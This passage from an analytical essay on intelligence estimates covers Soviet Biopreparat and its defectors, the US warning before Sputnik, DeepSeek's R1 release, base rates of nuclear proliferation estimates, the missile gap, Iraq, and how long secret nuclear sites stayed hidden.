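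The United States had some knowledge of the older program from captured German officers, who had questioned Soviet prisoners about it during the Second World War and told the Americans in 1945 what they had learned. Some of this information proved wrong, but Zilinskas considers much of it worthwhile.

The new program was much harder to detect. A few reports hinted that civilian institutions were involved, such as a 1982 cable on reported links between people at a Moscow medical university and weapons work in Sverdlovsk. The US government first formally charged the Soviet Union with noncompliance in a January 1984 report to Congress, according to the State Department (2025). In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused the Soviet Union of quickly applying new biotechnology to an offensive program. The United States was therefore right about the program's existence and direction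 three years before anyone defected. Wampler and Blanton nevertheless conclude that the Reagan administration's allegations, which critics thought alarmist, understated the problem.

Davis blames governments for some of this. After Nixon's decision they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and specialists moved to other jobs or retired. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis calls the attitude "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. He makes a good case that governments did not look very hard, but even with more analysts, they would have had to tell a weapons institute from a vaccine institute without going inside. The Soviet Union concealed the size of the program, but Western intelligence suspected it existed, and many officials did not take that suspicion seriously.

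### Two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas gives March. Hoffman's date fits better because Soviet officials began preparing for awkward questions only that winter. Pasechnik told the British how large Biopreparat was and that its scientists were using genetic engineering to create new weapons. The British quietly shared his account with the United States.

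A satellite image or an intercepted message could show that something had happened at one site, but Pasechnik could explain how the sites fitted together and what they were for, which the civil cover hid. Over the next two years, his evidence helped government specialists persuade their leaders that the threat was real.

Moscow knew that Pasechnik could expose the program but chose to keep lying. Hoffman's account rests on internal papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, had kept. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry drafted a resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all the earlier claims that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The ministry withdrew the language the next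 day.

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Gorbachev what Hoffman describes as a very selective history of the program. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to each other and to their president as well as to foreigners. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before then. Later that week the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who said he didn't think it could be so but would check. In August Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, although by Hoffman's account he knew about the concealment when he said so.

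After long negotiations, a British and American team visited Biopreparat facilities for the first time in January 1991. The experts left more suspicious, but the Soviet denials continued. The visit did more to undermine the cover story than to prove what had gone on in each building.

The second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew more about the whole system than Pasechnik did. He defected in 1992, and his account supported Pasechnik's and raised the American estimate of the program's scale. According to Davis, it also convinced Britain and the United States that offensive work was continuing, and they were certain enough to challenge the new Russian government openly as late as 1993.

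By then Yeltsin was president of Russia, and in February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and that an accident at a military facility had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In April he issued a decree promising to comply with the Convention. His admission is strong evidence that the program existed, because it embarrassed his own country, but weaker evidence about the details. He believed the KGB and the military had lied to him, and he complained that experts were still trying to hide the truth from him. The American government did not learn the full extent of one large plant in Kazakhstan until 1995, when the newly independent republic let a team visit.

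### How good is the evidence?

Nearly everything historians know about the program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas writes that the program's own records remain classified, and that none of the officers who ran it has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Katayev's papers are a partial exception, but they mostly concern the cover-up. The civilian scientists heard about military plans only from military colleagues, at work or in relaxed moments. Pasechnik's account of how the program began is also second-hand. He described a memorandum from Ovchinnikov to the party leadership that he knew about only from friends.

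The balance between the civil and military sides is uncertain. By Davis's figures, the ministry's sites employed fewer than a quarter of the staff, but in another article Zilinskas calls the ministry's part the larger and more important one. He may mean the work rather than the headcount. Outsiders have too little evidence to decide.

Specialists also disagree about how usable the weapons were. Davis writes that missiles with biological warheads were available before 1985 and that the army had assigned particular weapons to the battlefield, rear areas and cities. Zilinskas states flatly that the Soviet Union developed no weapons for battlefield use. He thinks the military could have used its weapons behind the front or against the survivors of a nuclear war, but presents this as conjecture based on interviews with scientists who had no access to the plans.

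Interviews conducted with senior Soviet military planners from 1990 to 1993 add to the doubt. The two volumes that American researchers compiled from them discuss nuclear weapons at length and chemical weapons more briefly, but never mention biological ones. Zilinskas attributes the omission to secrecy, which is the likelier explanation because so few people held the clearance. But the planners would also have had little to say if biological weapons hardly figured in their war plans. The testimony is much stronger on Biopreparat's existence and how it worked than on what its products would have done in a war.

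### Russia's program today

Russian officials soon retreated from Yeltsin's admission. In 1998 a defense ministry general again denied that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and suggested that sabotage was the most likely cause. After Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials described the whole Soviet program as defensive.

American accusations have also varied. Arms Control Today (2005) reported that the State Department's compliance report that year accused Russia of still maintaining an offensive program. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, a later report made a weaker claim, noting dual-use activity and Russia's failure to document that it had dismantled the Soviet program.

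The April 2025 report, which covers 2024, returned to the stronger charge. The State Department assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and that it absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. It cites as public evidence incomplete and misleading declarations, a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program, military sites still closed to outsiders, and expensive renovations at a defense ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad. Baker and Shevardnadze were heading to that town, then called Zagorsk, in the limousine in 1990.

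In a 2025 statement at the United Nations, Russia accused other states of violating the Biological Weapons Convention and claimed to have "consistently implemented all its provisions in full" itself. The public American evidence is consistent with an offensive program, but also with a military that does secret defensive research and refuses to admit what its predecessors did. The State Department says it may provide more information at a higher classification, so outsiders cannot judge how much stronger its full case is.

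## Were Sputnik and DeepSeek surprises to the experts?

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on October 4, 1957. The launch alarmed Americans so much that people still speak of a "Sputnik moment" when a rival suddenly seems more advanced than they had thought. Commentators used the phrase widely in January 2025, when China's DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Soviet Union had promised a satellite two years in advance, and DeepSeek had published much of its method before investors took notice. By contrast, the Soviet Union hid the purpose of Biopreparat for as long as it could.

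### The warnings before Sputnik

In October 1954 an international council of scientific unions called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a research program running from July 1957 to December 1958. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite, and the Soviet Union soon made a similar announcement.

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, uses American analysts' estimates to show that they took the Soviet satellite plan seriously. In December 1955 the American intelligence agencies said in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviet Union spared no expense. In March 1957 the agencies judged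 in another National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

Soviet scientists often talked about their satellite, but their statements conflicted. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, the program's lead scientist, had said the satellite might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. Analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to get the Americans to slow down. Another Soviet remark, that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes, led them to guess the wrong launch site. In July 1957 the CIA heard that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague to expect the launch in September or October. But another Soviet scientist said at a conference in Washington that the satellite was still being tested. The CIA circulated a report of this on September 30,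 and Sputnik went up on the last day of the conference.

The agencies also had secret evidence, which *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David 2020) reconstructs from declassified documents. In 1955 they learned from intercepted communications that the Soviet military was building what might be a missile site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. By the spring of 1957 analysts thought that within a year the Soviet Union might use the site to launch a satellite or to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On August 28 a U-2 spy plane took the first good photographs of Tyuratam, which showed that it was ready or nearly ready for launches. *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* (Smith) adds that the launch complex was significantly larger than expected. But preparations for a satellite launch looked much like preparations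 for a missile test, because the same rocket could do both.

(Ryan and Keeley write that Allen Dulles, the director of Central Intelligence, briefed President Eisenhower on U-2 evidence about Tyuratam on May 10. By David's more detailed chronology, no U-2 photographed the site before August 5, so the evidence in May probably came from intercepts.)

### Success or failure?

Ryan and Keeley consider Sputnik an intelligence success, but the introduction to David's collection lists it among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. The two judgments differ mainly because they refer to different kinds of warning. Strategic warning means knowing that an event is likely within a certain period, and tactical warning means knowing when it will happen. The agencies had strategic warning of Sputnik, but they had no equipment that could detect a launch from Tyuratam, so they learned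 of it from the Soviet announcement. They had learned of the first Soviet ICBM flight the same way, five days after it took place on August 21. They heard about the second from a remark Khrushchev made to a French politician.

Even the strategic warning was less exact than it later seemed. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that it had estimated when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite but had not predicted that it would. On October 10, Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that the launch was no surprise, because the agencies had estimated the previous November that it would be possible any time after November 1957. By that account, Sputnik launched a month earlier than the agencies had thought possible. The written estimates that Ryan and Keeley quote were more accurate than Dulles's summary of them.

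Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, later claimed that by May 1957 her unit had information that the Soviets would launch Sputnik between September 20 and October 4. She said that Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division in the Office of Scientific Intelligence, refused to circulate it because it came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said. She bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen.

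If Page was right, the CIA had tactical warning and dismissed it, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had dismissed the report on the Type 93 torpedo. But Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave a launch date. Herbert Scoville, who directed scientific intelligence at the time, said in 1961 that his analysts had "no really hard facts to go on". Page was speaking years later, and she probably remembered the information as earlier and firmer than it was. Still, the July report gave the right months, and White's distrust would explain why it had so little effect.

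### What the government misjudged

Eisenhower's advisers had warned him that it mattered who launched the first satellite. Richard Bissell, a CIA official, urged in 1954 that the United States win the prestige of being first. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant to the president, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The National Security Council's satellite policy that month also mentioned the prestige at stake.

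Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which could not be ready before 1958 because two stages of its rocket were still under development. The Army had proposed to launch a year earlier with its existing Redstone rocket. Eisenhower had good reasons. He wanted to keep military rocket technology secret and avoid delaying the missile program. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, which spy satellites would need. At the October 10 meeting, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, observed that Sputnik had helped establish this right by passing over nearly every country without a protest.

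Eisenhower had knowingly accepted the risk that the Soviet Union would launch a satellite first, but he misjudged how the public would react. Lehman (2016) writes in *"Sputnik-like" Events* that the government had raised expectations of American leadership without preparing people for a Soviet success. After the launch, Eisenhower said it did not worry him, but reporters were skeptical. According to American Heritage, a history magazine, Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-range rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought the Soviet Union could destroy most American cities within hours.

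Congress was surprised largely because the administration had told it so little. The CIA had briefed a few senior members on the satellite, but a January 1958 memo lists eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two congressional committees in 1956 and 1957, with no record that any covered the satellite estimate. Representative William Minshall accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch", but he had probably never heard its estimates. In November 1957 Dulles advised Eisenhower to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, which might have calmed the critics, but Eisenhower kept it secret.

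Quarles told the council that Soviet long-range rocketry was also more advanced than officials had believed. In March 1957 the agencies had expected a prototype ICBM that could carry 1,500 pounds over 5,500 nautical miles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. In November 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. Analysts worked out from its weight that the same rocket could already carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,500 nautical miles. The Soviet Union had advertised the satellite but concealed the rocket's power. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, Soviet security hid almost all of the industrial work behind the missiles.

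The administration was also too confident about its own rocket, Vanguard. On December 5 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen Dulles's brother, asked the National Security Council to stop announcing launches before a satellite was in orbit. The Navy had just postponed its first attempt in front of the press. On December 6 Vanguard exploded on the launch pad.

### A rocket is not a missile force

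Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers had built a powerful rocket, but much weaker evidence that the Soviet Union had many missiles or soon would. Many Americans drew that second conclusion anyway and began to fear a "missile gap". Parkinson and Potter report that the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1960. The American estimate that the first usable Soviet missile would come in 1960 or 1961 had therefore been about right, although the estimate of the rocket's power was too low.

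The Soviet lead in space was also narrower than it looked. The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on January 31, 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. It used an Army rocket, which supports the view that the United States could have launched a satellite first if Eisenhower had wanted to. But Explorer weighed only 31 pounds, and Lehman writes that its success did little to change public opinion.

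According to Lehman, Sputnik also made reports of a huge, advanced Soviet biological weapons program more believable, and American officials worried about a "bug gap". In fact, Stalin's purges and official hostility to genetics had left Soviet microbiology weak. The program's major modernization came years later, and American officials worried much less about it once Biopreparat existed than they had after Sputnik.

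### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after the US Commerce Department published rules to control worldwide access to advanced AI chips. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes how American policy swung from great confidence to self-doubt within that week. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 only four months earlier. R1 performed about as well as o1, and DeepSeek charged developers roughly 4 percent of OpenAI's price. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

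Most of the evidence about DeepSeek's efficiency was already public. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it released in late December 2024 with several new techniques that cut the cost of training and running a model. Its technical report on V3 put the final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many people nevertheless compared it with the total budgets of American companies, which cover research, staff and buying chips.

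DeepSeek was much less open about its hardware. It acknowledged that American export controls limited its chip supply, but outsiders disagreed widely about how many chips it owned, including H100s, which the United States had barred from sale to China in 2022, and H800s, which it barred in 2023. Without that number, nobody outside the company could say what the whole effort had cost or how much further DeepSeek could go. Outsiders couldn't work this out from the low price either, since a company can sell access at a loss or a thin margin.

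Rhodium Group partly supports Langan Riekhof and Lin's view of R1 as a visible case. It says rivals to o1 were bound to appear quickly, but finds it shocking that a little-known Chinese startup produced the first one. Specialists had good reason to expect a model like R1 at about that time, but less reason to expect it from DeepSeek. Investors had been able to read the V3 report for about a month, but few would have read a technical paper from a company they hardly knew. R1 gave them a product they could try and a price they could compare with OpenAI's.

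The market's conclusion about chips was also doubtful. Rhodium Group argued at the time that better methods make computing power more valuable rather than replace it, because developers with more chips can use the same methods to train larger models. Later events have mostly supported this view. As of October 2026, American companies still have the strongest models, and analysts usually measure Chinese developers' lag in months. R1 was therefore good evidence that China could follow quickly, but not that it was about to take the lead. American officials had predicted that the gap would widen as newer Nvidia chips spread outside China, but the American lead alone does not show that export controls caused it.

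### Where the analogy fails

The Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek's R1 matched a kind of model that an American company had already released. Sputnik would have been a closer parallel to R1 if it had been a cheap copy of an American satellite, launched four months after the original.

DeepSeek also disclosed far more than the Soviet Union did. In 2025 it published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training, so anyone with the technical knowledge could immediately use its techniques and check most of what mattered about the model, except the number of chips behind it. The Soviet Union kept its rocket so secret that it left it out of the military parade in Moscow a month after Sputnik. American analysts in 1957 had to infer the rocket's power from the weight of what it carried, and the best evidence on Soviet plans was classified.

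The two shocks also pushed spending in opposite directions. Sputnik persuaded Americans that they were doing too little, and the government spent much more on science, missiles and space and created a new Pentagon research agency. R1 made investors fear that American companies were spending too much. A government that treated R1 as a second Sputnik might have concluded that it needed a crash program to catch up, even though its own companies were still ahead.

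## How often do governments misjudge hidden programs, and in which direction?

Famous surprises can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals, because historians seldom write about estimates that turned out right. A fair count must compare a whole set of estimates, including the correct ones, with what later came to light. Researchers have done this mainly for nuclear weapons, where governments have declassified many estimates and the outcomes are fairly clear. Their results conflict, even on whether intelligence agencies usually err toward alarm or complacency.

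### Counting nuclear estimates

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, reviewed American intelligence on 16 countries suspected of pursuing nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. In 2010 he found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*. Montgomery blamed many of the errors on policy, saying that warnings about a country grew more ominous as relations with it got worse. He and Adam Mount published a study on the same question, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

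Later evidence weakened Montgomery's main example. In the early 2000s, American analysts said that North Korea had added a uranium enrichment program to its plutonium program. Montgomery doubted this because buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, did not prove that North Korea had a developed program. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges. The analysts may still have exaggerated how advanced the program was by 2002, but North Korea no longer looks like a clear overestimate. Without it, the count of overestimates falls from nine of 16 to eight, which is no longer a majority.

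Alex Bollfrass spent several years comparing Cold War intelligence archives. In Good Authority, a political science site, he calculates that American and British estimates of nuclear proliferation were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. He also found that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He considers the inflated American estimate of Iraq in 2003 a major exception.

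Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on larger and more complex programs, and on those that imported a lot of equipment. Imports give analysts a supply chain to watch, but Montgomery's work suggests why this may not improve their estimates. He argues that secret foreign help is often poor, and that Libya and Iraq failed to build a bomb despite getting plenty of it. An analyst who judges progress by purchases will therefore overrate a country like Libya. But American and British intelligence underestimated Pakistan, which also relied on imports.

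The most detailed public data are in Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021). He scored assessments in National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. An assessment counted as correct if it gave more than even odds to something that happened, or less than even odds to something that did not. Miller left out 54 assessments that used words such as "could" or "might", which nobody can prove wrong. Close to 80 percent of the other 199 were correct.

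During those ten years, the agencies' errors shifted from mostly false alarms to mostly misses. Accuracy rates in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* imply 18 false alarms and 4 misses among the 43 testable assessments the agencies made in 1957 and 1958. For 1960 to 1966, they imply 8 false alarms and 13 misses among 156 assessments.

The early estimates were also far too confident. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies made 14 forecasts with complete certainty, and only 6 came true. In the later period, 29 of 31 such forecasts did. The appendix also uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. For the countries the agencies had marked in 1958 as intelligence targets, the score was 0.52 in the first two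 years, worse than always saying 50 percent, and 0.065 afterwards.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. They had begun to assess the spread of nuclear weapons systematically only in the late 1950s, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Miller also checked several other explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy gave the subject more attention, but accuracy had already improved in 1960. The new Corona spy satellites mostly photographed other countries' nuclear sites. The estimates also did not become vaguer.

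Learning is a good explanation, but these figures have limited value for judging rivals' secret programs. The countries that the agencies repeatedly got wrong in the 1950s and then mostly got right were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. None was a rival of the United States, and most were allies whose officials Americans could talk to. Assessments of Israel, which was hiding a real program, instead became less accurate after 1958. In January 1961 an official post-mortem examined why American intelligence had not detected the program sooner. The agencies were right about South Africa, which also built bombs in secret, in one of three assessments.

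Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree partly because Montgomery gives each country one verdict, while Bollfrass scores each estimate. If an agency assesses a country 20 times, with an independent 90 percent chance of being right each time, the chance that it never errs is about 12 percent. Real estimates are not independent, since analysts tend to repeat last year's judgment, but an agency can still be right most of the time and wrong at some point about most countries. The difference in counting does not explain why they disagree about the direction of the errors. They may have judged hard cases differently.

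### When is an estimate wrong?

In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass's comparison of American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina, treats the forecast as literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have felt misled.

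American intelligence agencies misjudged India's nuclear program in both directions. Days after China's first test in October 1964, they thought that India would probably decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years and that it could produce about a dozen by 1970. India did not have a deliverable weapon until about 1990. In 1972, the agencies estimated a roughly even chance that India would conduct a test in the next several years, and correctly predicted that India would call it peaceful. They then paid less attention to the program and gave no warning of the test in May 1974. Afterwards, they overestimated how quickly India would turn its device into an arsenal.

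Clear overestimates were a minority of the judgments on both countries. According to the study, analysts tended to exaggerate when they expected an arms race, as they did after the Chinese test.

An estimate can also be right by luck. In 1979 and 1980 British analysts correctly reported no sign that Argentina was making nuclear weapons, but they did not know it was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. If they had known, they might well have given a more alarming and less accurate answer.

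Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, grades warnings separately on whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders took it seriously, rather than scoring them simply as successes or failures. Each grade uses a five-level scale from complete failure to full success. The early American report on Japan's oxygen torpedo, for example, would do well on analysis but badly on what happened next. A single failing grade would hide this difference, and reformers might try to fix the wrong part of the system.

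The scheme is better for diagnosing individual cases than for counting failures across many. Two readers could easily disagree over whether a failure was "moderate" or "significant", and to calculate a base rate, someone still has to decide whether each estimate was close enough to the truth. Researchers can both diagnose and count if they first score each estimate's accuracy and then separately examine what the government did with it.

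### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. In a special estimate of December 1957, they predicted that it could have 500 within two or three years of fielding its first few. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers.

British analysts came closer on the intercontinental missiles, but for most of the period they did rather poorly on the shorter-range ones. They worked from very similar raw intelligence, so the difference must have come mostly from what each country's analysts assumed about Soviet plans.

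American analysts also had a reason to guess high. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, writes in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that they sometimes hedged toward the most plausible worst case. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to prepare more than it needed to.

Garthoff objects that Soviet forces were partly a response to American ones, a possibility that analysts almost never considered. The United States expanded its missile force quickly, partly because of the supposed missile gap, and by 1962 it was far ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to make up for this. If they are right, overestimating Soviet forces as a precaution was much more dangerous than the analysts had supposed.

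The agencies then made the opposite mistake. In September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already arriving in Cuba, they told the president that Soviet deliveries were mainly improving the island's air and coastal defenses. They acknowledged in the estimate, reprinted in part in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, that the Soviet Union might be tempted to add more offensive weapons, such as light bombers and submarines.

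Albert Wohlstetter (1974), a strategist and Roberta Wohlstetter's husband, disputed the view that overestimates drive arms races and that each innovation sets off another irreversible round of spending. He pointed out that after the missile gap, American officials spent much of the 1960s underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. These underestimates weaken the claim that intelligence always exaggerates, but they don't settle whether the exaggeration of the late 1950s did harm.

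A similar dispute began in 1995, when US intelligence agencies judged that no new country would build a missile able to reach the contiguous United States within 15 years, and said they were "likely to detect any indigenous long-range missile program many years before deployment". The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* called this far too optimistic and suggested that North Korea could deploy a missile able to reach Alaska and Hawaii in three to five years. According to the Cato Institute's *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a commission appointed by Congress and chaired by Donald Rumsfeld also concluded in 1998 that the agencies had understated the threat. The commission said that a rogue state could build such a missile within five years of deciding to.

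North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, so the 15-year forecast was right. The commission's warning is harder to judge because it depended on a decision that outsiders could not date. But the agencies later underestimated how fast North Korea was moving. Bollfrass cites a *New York Times* report that officials had told the new Trump administration it had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city, but North Korea tested one within months.

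### Iraq before 1991 and before 2003

Western governments knew in the 1980s that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but not how hard it was working on them. Iraq misled International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who were checking the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it, so few analysts thought to look for it. Iraq's biological program took longer to expose, and Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995.

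After the surprise of 1991, analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq could hide a large program from inspectors, so inspections that found nothing did not reassure them. But by then the program was mostly gone. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991, without witnesses or complete records, so it could not prove that they no longer existed. It also deliberately left the matter unclear to deter Iran. Analysts therefore saw gaps in its accounts as signs of concealment, which they often had been before.

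The effect is clearest in the argument over aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they suited ordinary artillery rockets better. Declassified reports from the Energy Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency document this dispute (Wilson Center, 2013). The national estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view. Investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes had most likely been for rockets.

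Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, attributes the error to a policy climate that took active Iraqi weapons programs for granted. His explanation, which resembles Montgomery's, probably explains why the 2002 estimate was so confident, but not why so many people believed the basic claim. French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq still had some weapons, although their governments opposed the war. The earlier surprise and Iraq's own behavior are enough to explain the suspicion.

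The mistake about Iraq's weapons led the United States into a war and damaged its credibility. In early 2022, American intelligence warned in detail that Russia would invade Ukraine, but the French and German governments were not convinced. Ikani attributes much of their doubt to the memory of Iraq, reinforced by the American surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

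### How long do secret sites stay secret?

Another measure of misjudgment is how long a secret building stays secret. The table gives approximate dates for five nuclear sites. The dates for Argentina come from Bollfrass's comparison and from the National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*. The others come from the IAEA, public statements by American officials, and Siegfried Hecker, the scientist who visited the North Korean plant.

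| Site | Work began | Foreign intelligence knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina (enrichment) | 1978 | 1981 | November 1983 |
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | 2001 | By mid-2002; exact date not public | August 2002 |
| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008, after press reports in late 2007 |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | 2006, or 2007 by Iran's account | "Several years" before 2009, according to American officials | September 2009 |
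| Yongbyon, North Korea (enrichment) | April 2009, by North Korea's account | Not public | November 2010 |

Foreign intelligence may have taken about six years to identify the Syrian reactor but needed less than two years to find Natanz. According to the Jewish Policy Center, Israel's intelligence on the Syrian reactor blindsided its ally, the Bush administration.

As with the missiles in Cuba, how far the work had progressed matters more than how many years had passed. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor when it was nearly finished but had not yet run. Outsiders also learned of Pilcaniyeu, Natanz and Fordow before any of them had enriched uranium. Yongbyon was the only case in which the first public news was of a plant already operating, according to its owners. North Korea chose to reveal it. For years before that, according to StratNews Global's summary of an analysis by Lauren Cho, Washington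 had believed that negotiations had frozen North Korea's nuclear ambitions.

As with Biopreparat's institutes, finding a site did not always reveal its purpose. Only about a dozen people in Argentina knew of the whole project at Pilcaniyeu. According to a former Argentine official, an American diplomat asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, but the Argentines camouflaged everything and he left without learning anything. American intelligence may therefore have known about the site in 1981 without knowing that it was an enrichment plant. A 1984 American estimate also missed that Argentina had abandoned much of its nuclear program.

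Five sites are too few for an average delay, and the table leaves out any site that nobody has found.

### What the counts leave out

Like the table, the datasets of estimates leave out programs that stayed secret. For nuclear weapons the gap is probably small, because a finished program is hard to hide for decades and many countries have opened their archives. But some cases became known only because someone chose to disclose them. In August 1977 Soviet satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter, the Wilson Center reports. American satellites then photographed the site. South Africa went on to build six bombs and dismantled them before its president publicly disclosed them in 1993.

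Overestimates can go undiscovered too. To prove that a country did not have a program, someone needs access to its sites, records or scientists. The United States got that access in Iraq by invading. Without it, analysts can go on believing in a program that never existed or that ended years ago.

Secrecy also skews the public record toward failures. Agencies tend to keep successes classified because publishing them could expose sources and methods, while inquiries and journalists make failures public. Even old files are incomplete. *Desert Mystery*, a Wilson Center account of what foreign intelligence knew about Israel's nuclear program, describes a British register of nuclear intelligence reports with several titles blacked out. Its author suspects that most of these concern Israel. A 1980 British military report listed Israel's military assets down to its oil storage but never mentioned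 nuclear weapons.

A good warning may later be counted as a mistake. If the United States learns that an ally is thinking about building a nuclear bomb and talks it out of the idea, a researcher will later see a prediction that did not come true. Some of the apparent false alarms about West Germany in the 1950s may have been warnings of this kind, because some historians give American pressure much of the credit for West Germany's decision not to build a bomb.

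Hindsight also affects the scoring, because whoever codes an old estimate already knows what happened. A phrase like "a good chance" can look prescient or evasive depending on the outcome. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly and that the most important judgments are often classified. He therefore tested about 2,000 national security officials directly and found that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". This fits Miller's results for 1957 and 1958, but Friedman tested individual intuitions rather than estimates that several agencies had argued over for weeks.

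The record supports a rough base rate for one narrow question, which is how often American estimates were wrong when they said a country would not seek nuclear weapons. From 1960 to 1966 they were wrong 13 times out of 105, or about one in eight, and in 1957 and 1958 they were wrong 4 times out of 11. The error rate is probably higher for a rival that is actively hiding a program, because most of the countries in the data had little to hide and the agencies did worst on some of those that did. These figures also concern intentions, so they do not measure how often an agency that knows about a program misjudges its size or progress. On that question, the most favorable figure is Bollfrass's, at over 90 percent correct.

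The direction of error follows no reliable rule. American agencies overestimated rivals' programs in the late 1950s and before 2003, and underestimated them in the 1960s and before 1991. They seem to overestimate when they expect an arms race or have recently missed something, and to underestimate when they think a move would be out of character for a rival, as in Cuba. That pattern rests on a handful of cases, but it fits Betts's point that guarding against one mistake encourages the opposite one.

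## Why would a state hide a capability rather than show it?

A weapon can deter only a rival that knows about it, so a state that hides a weapon gives up one of its main benefits. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long illustrate the problem in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons. A rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviet Union has announced the machine, so it cannot deter him but will still retaliate.

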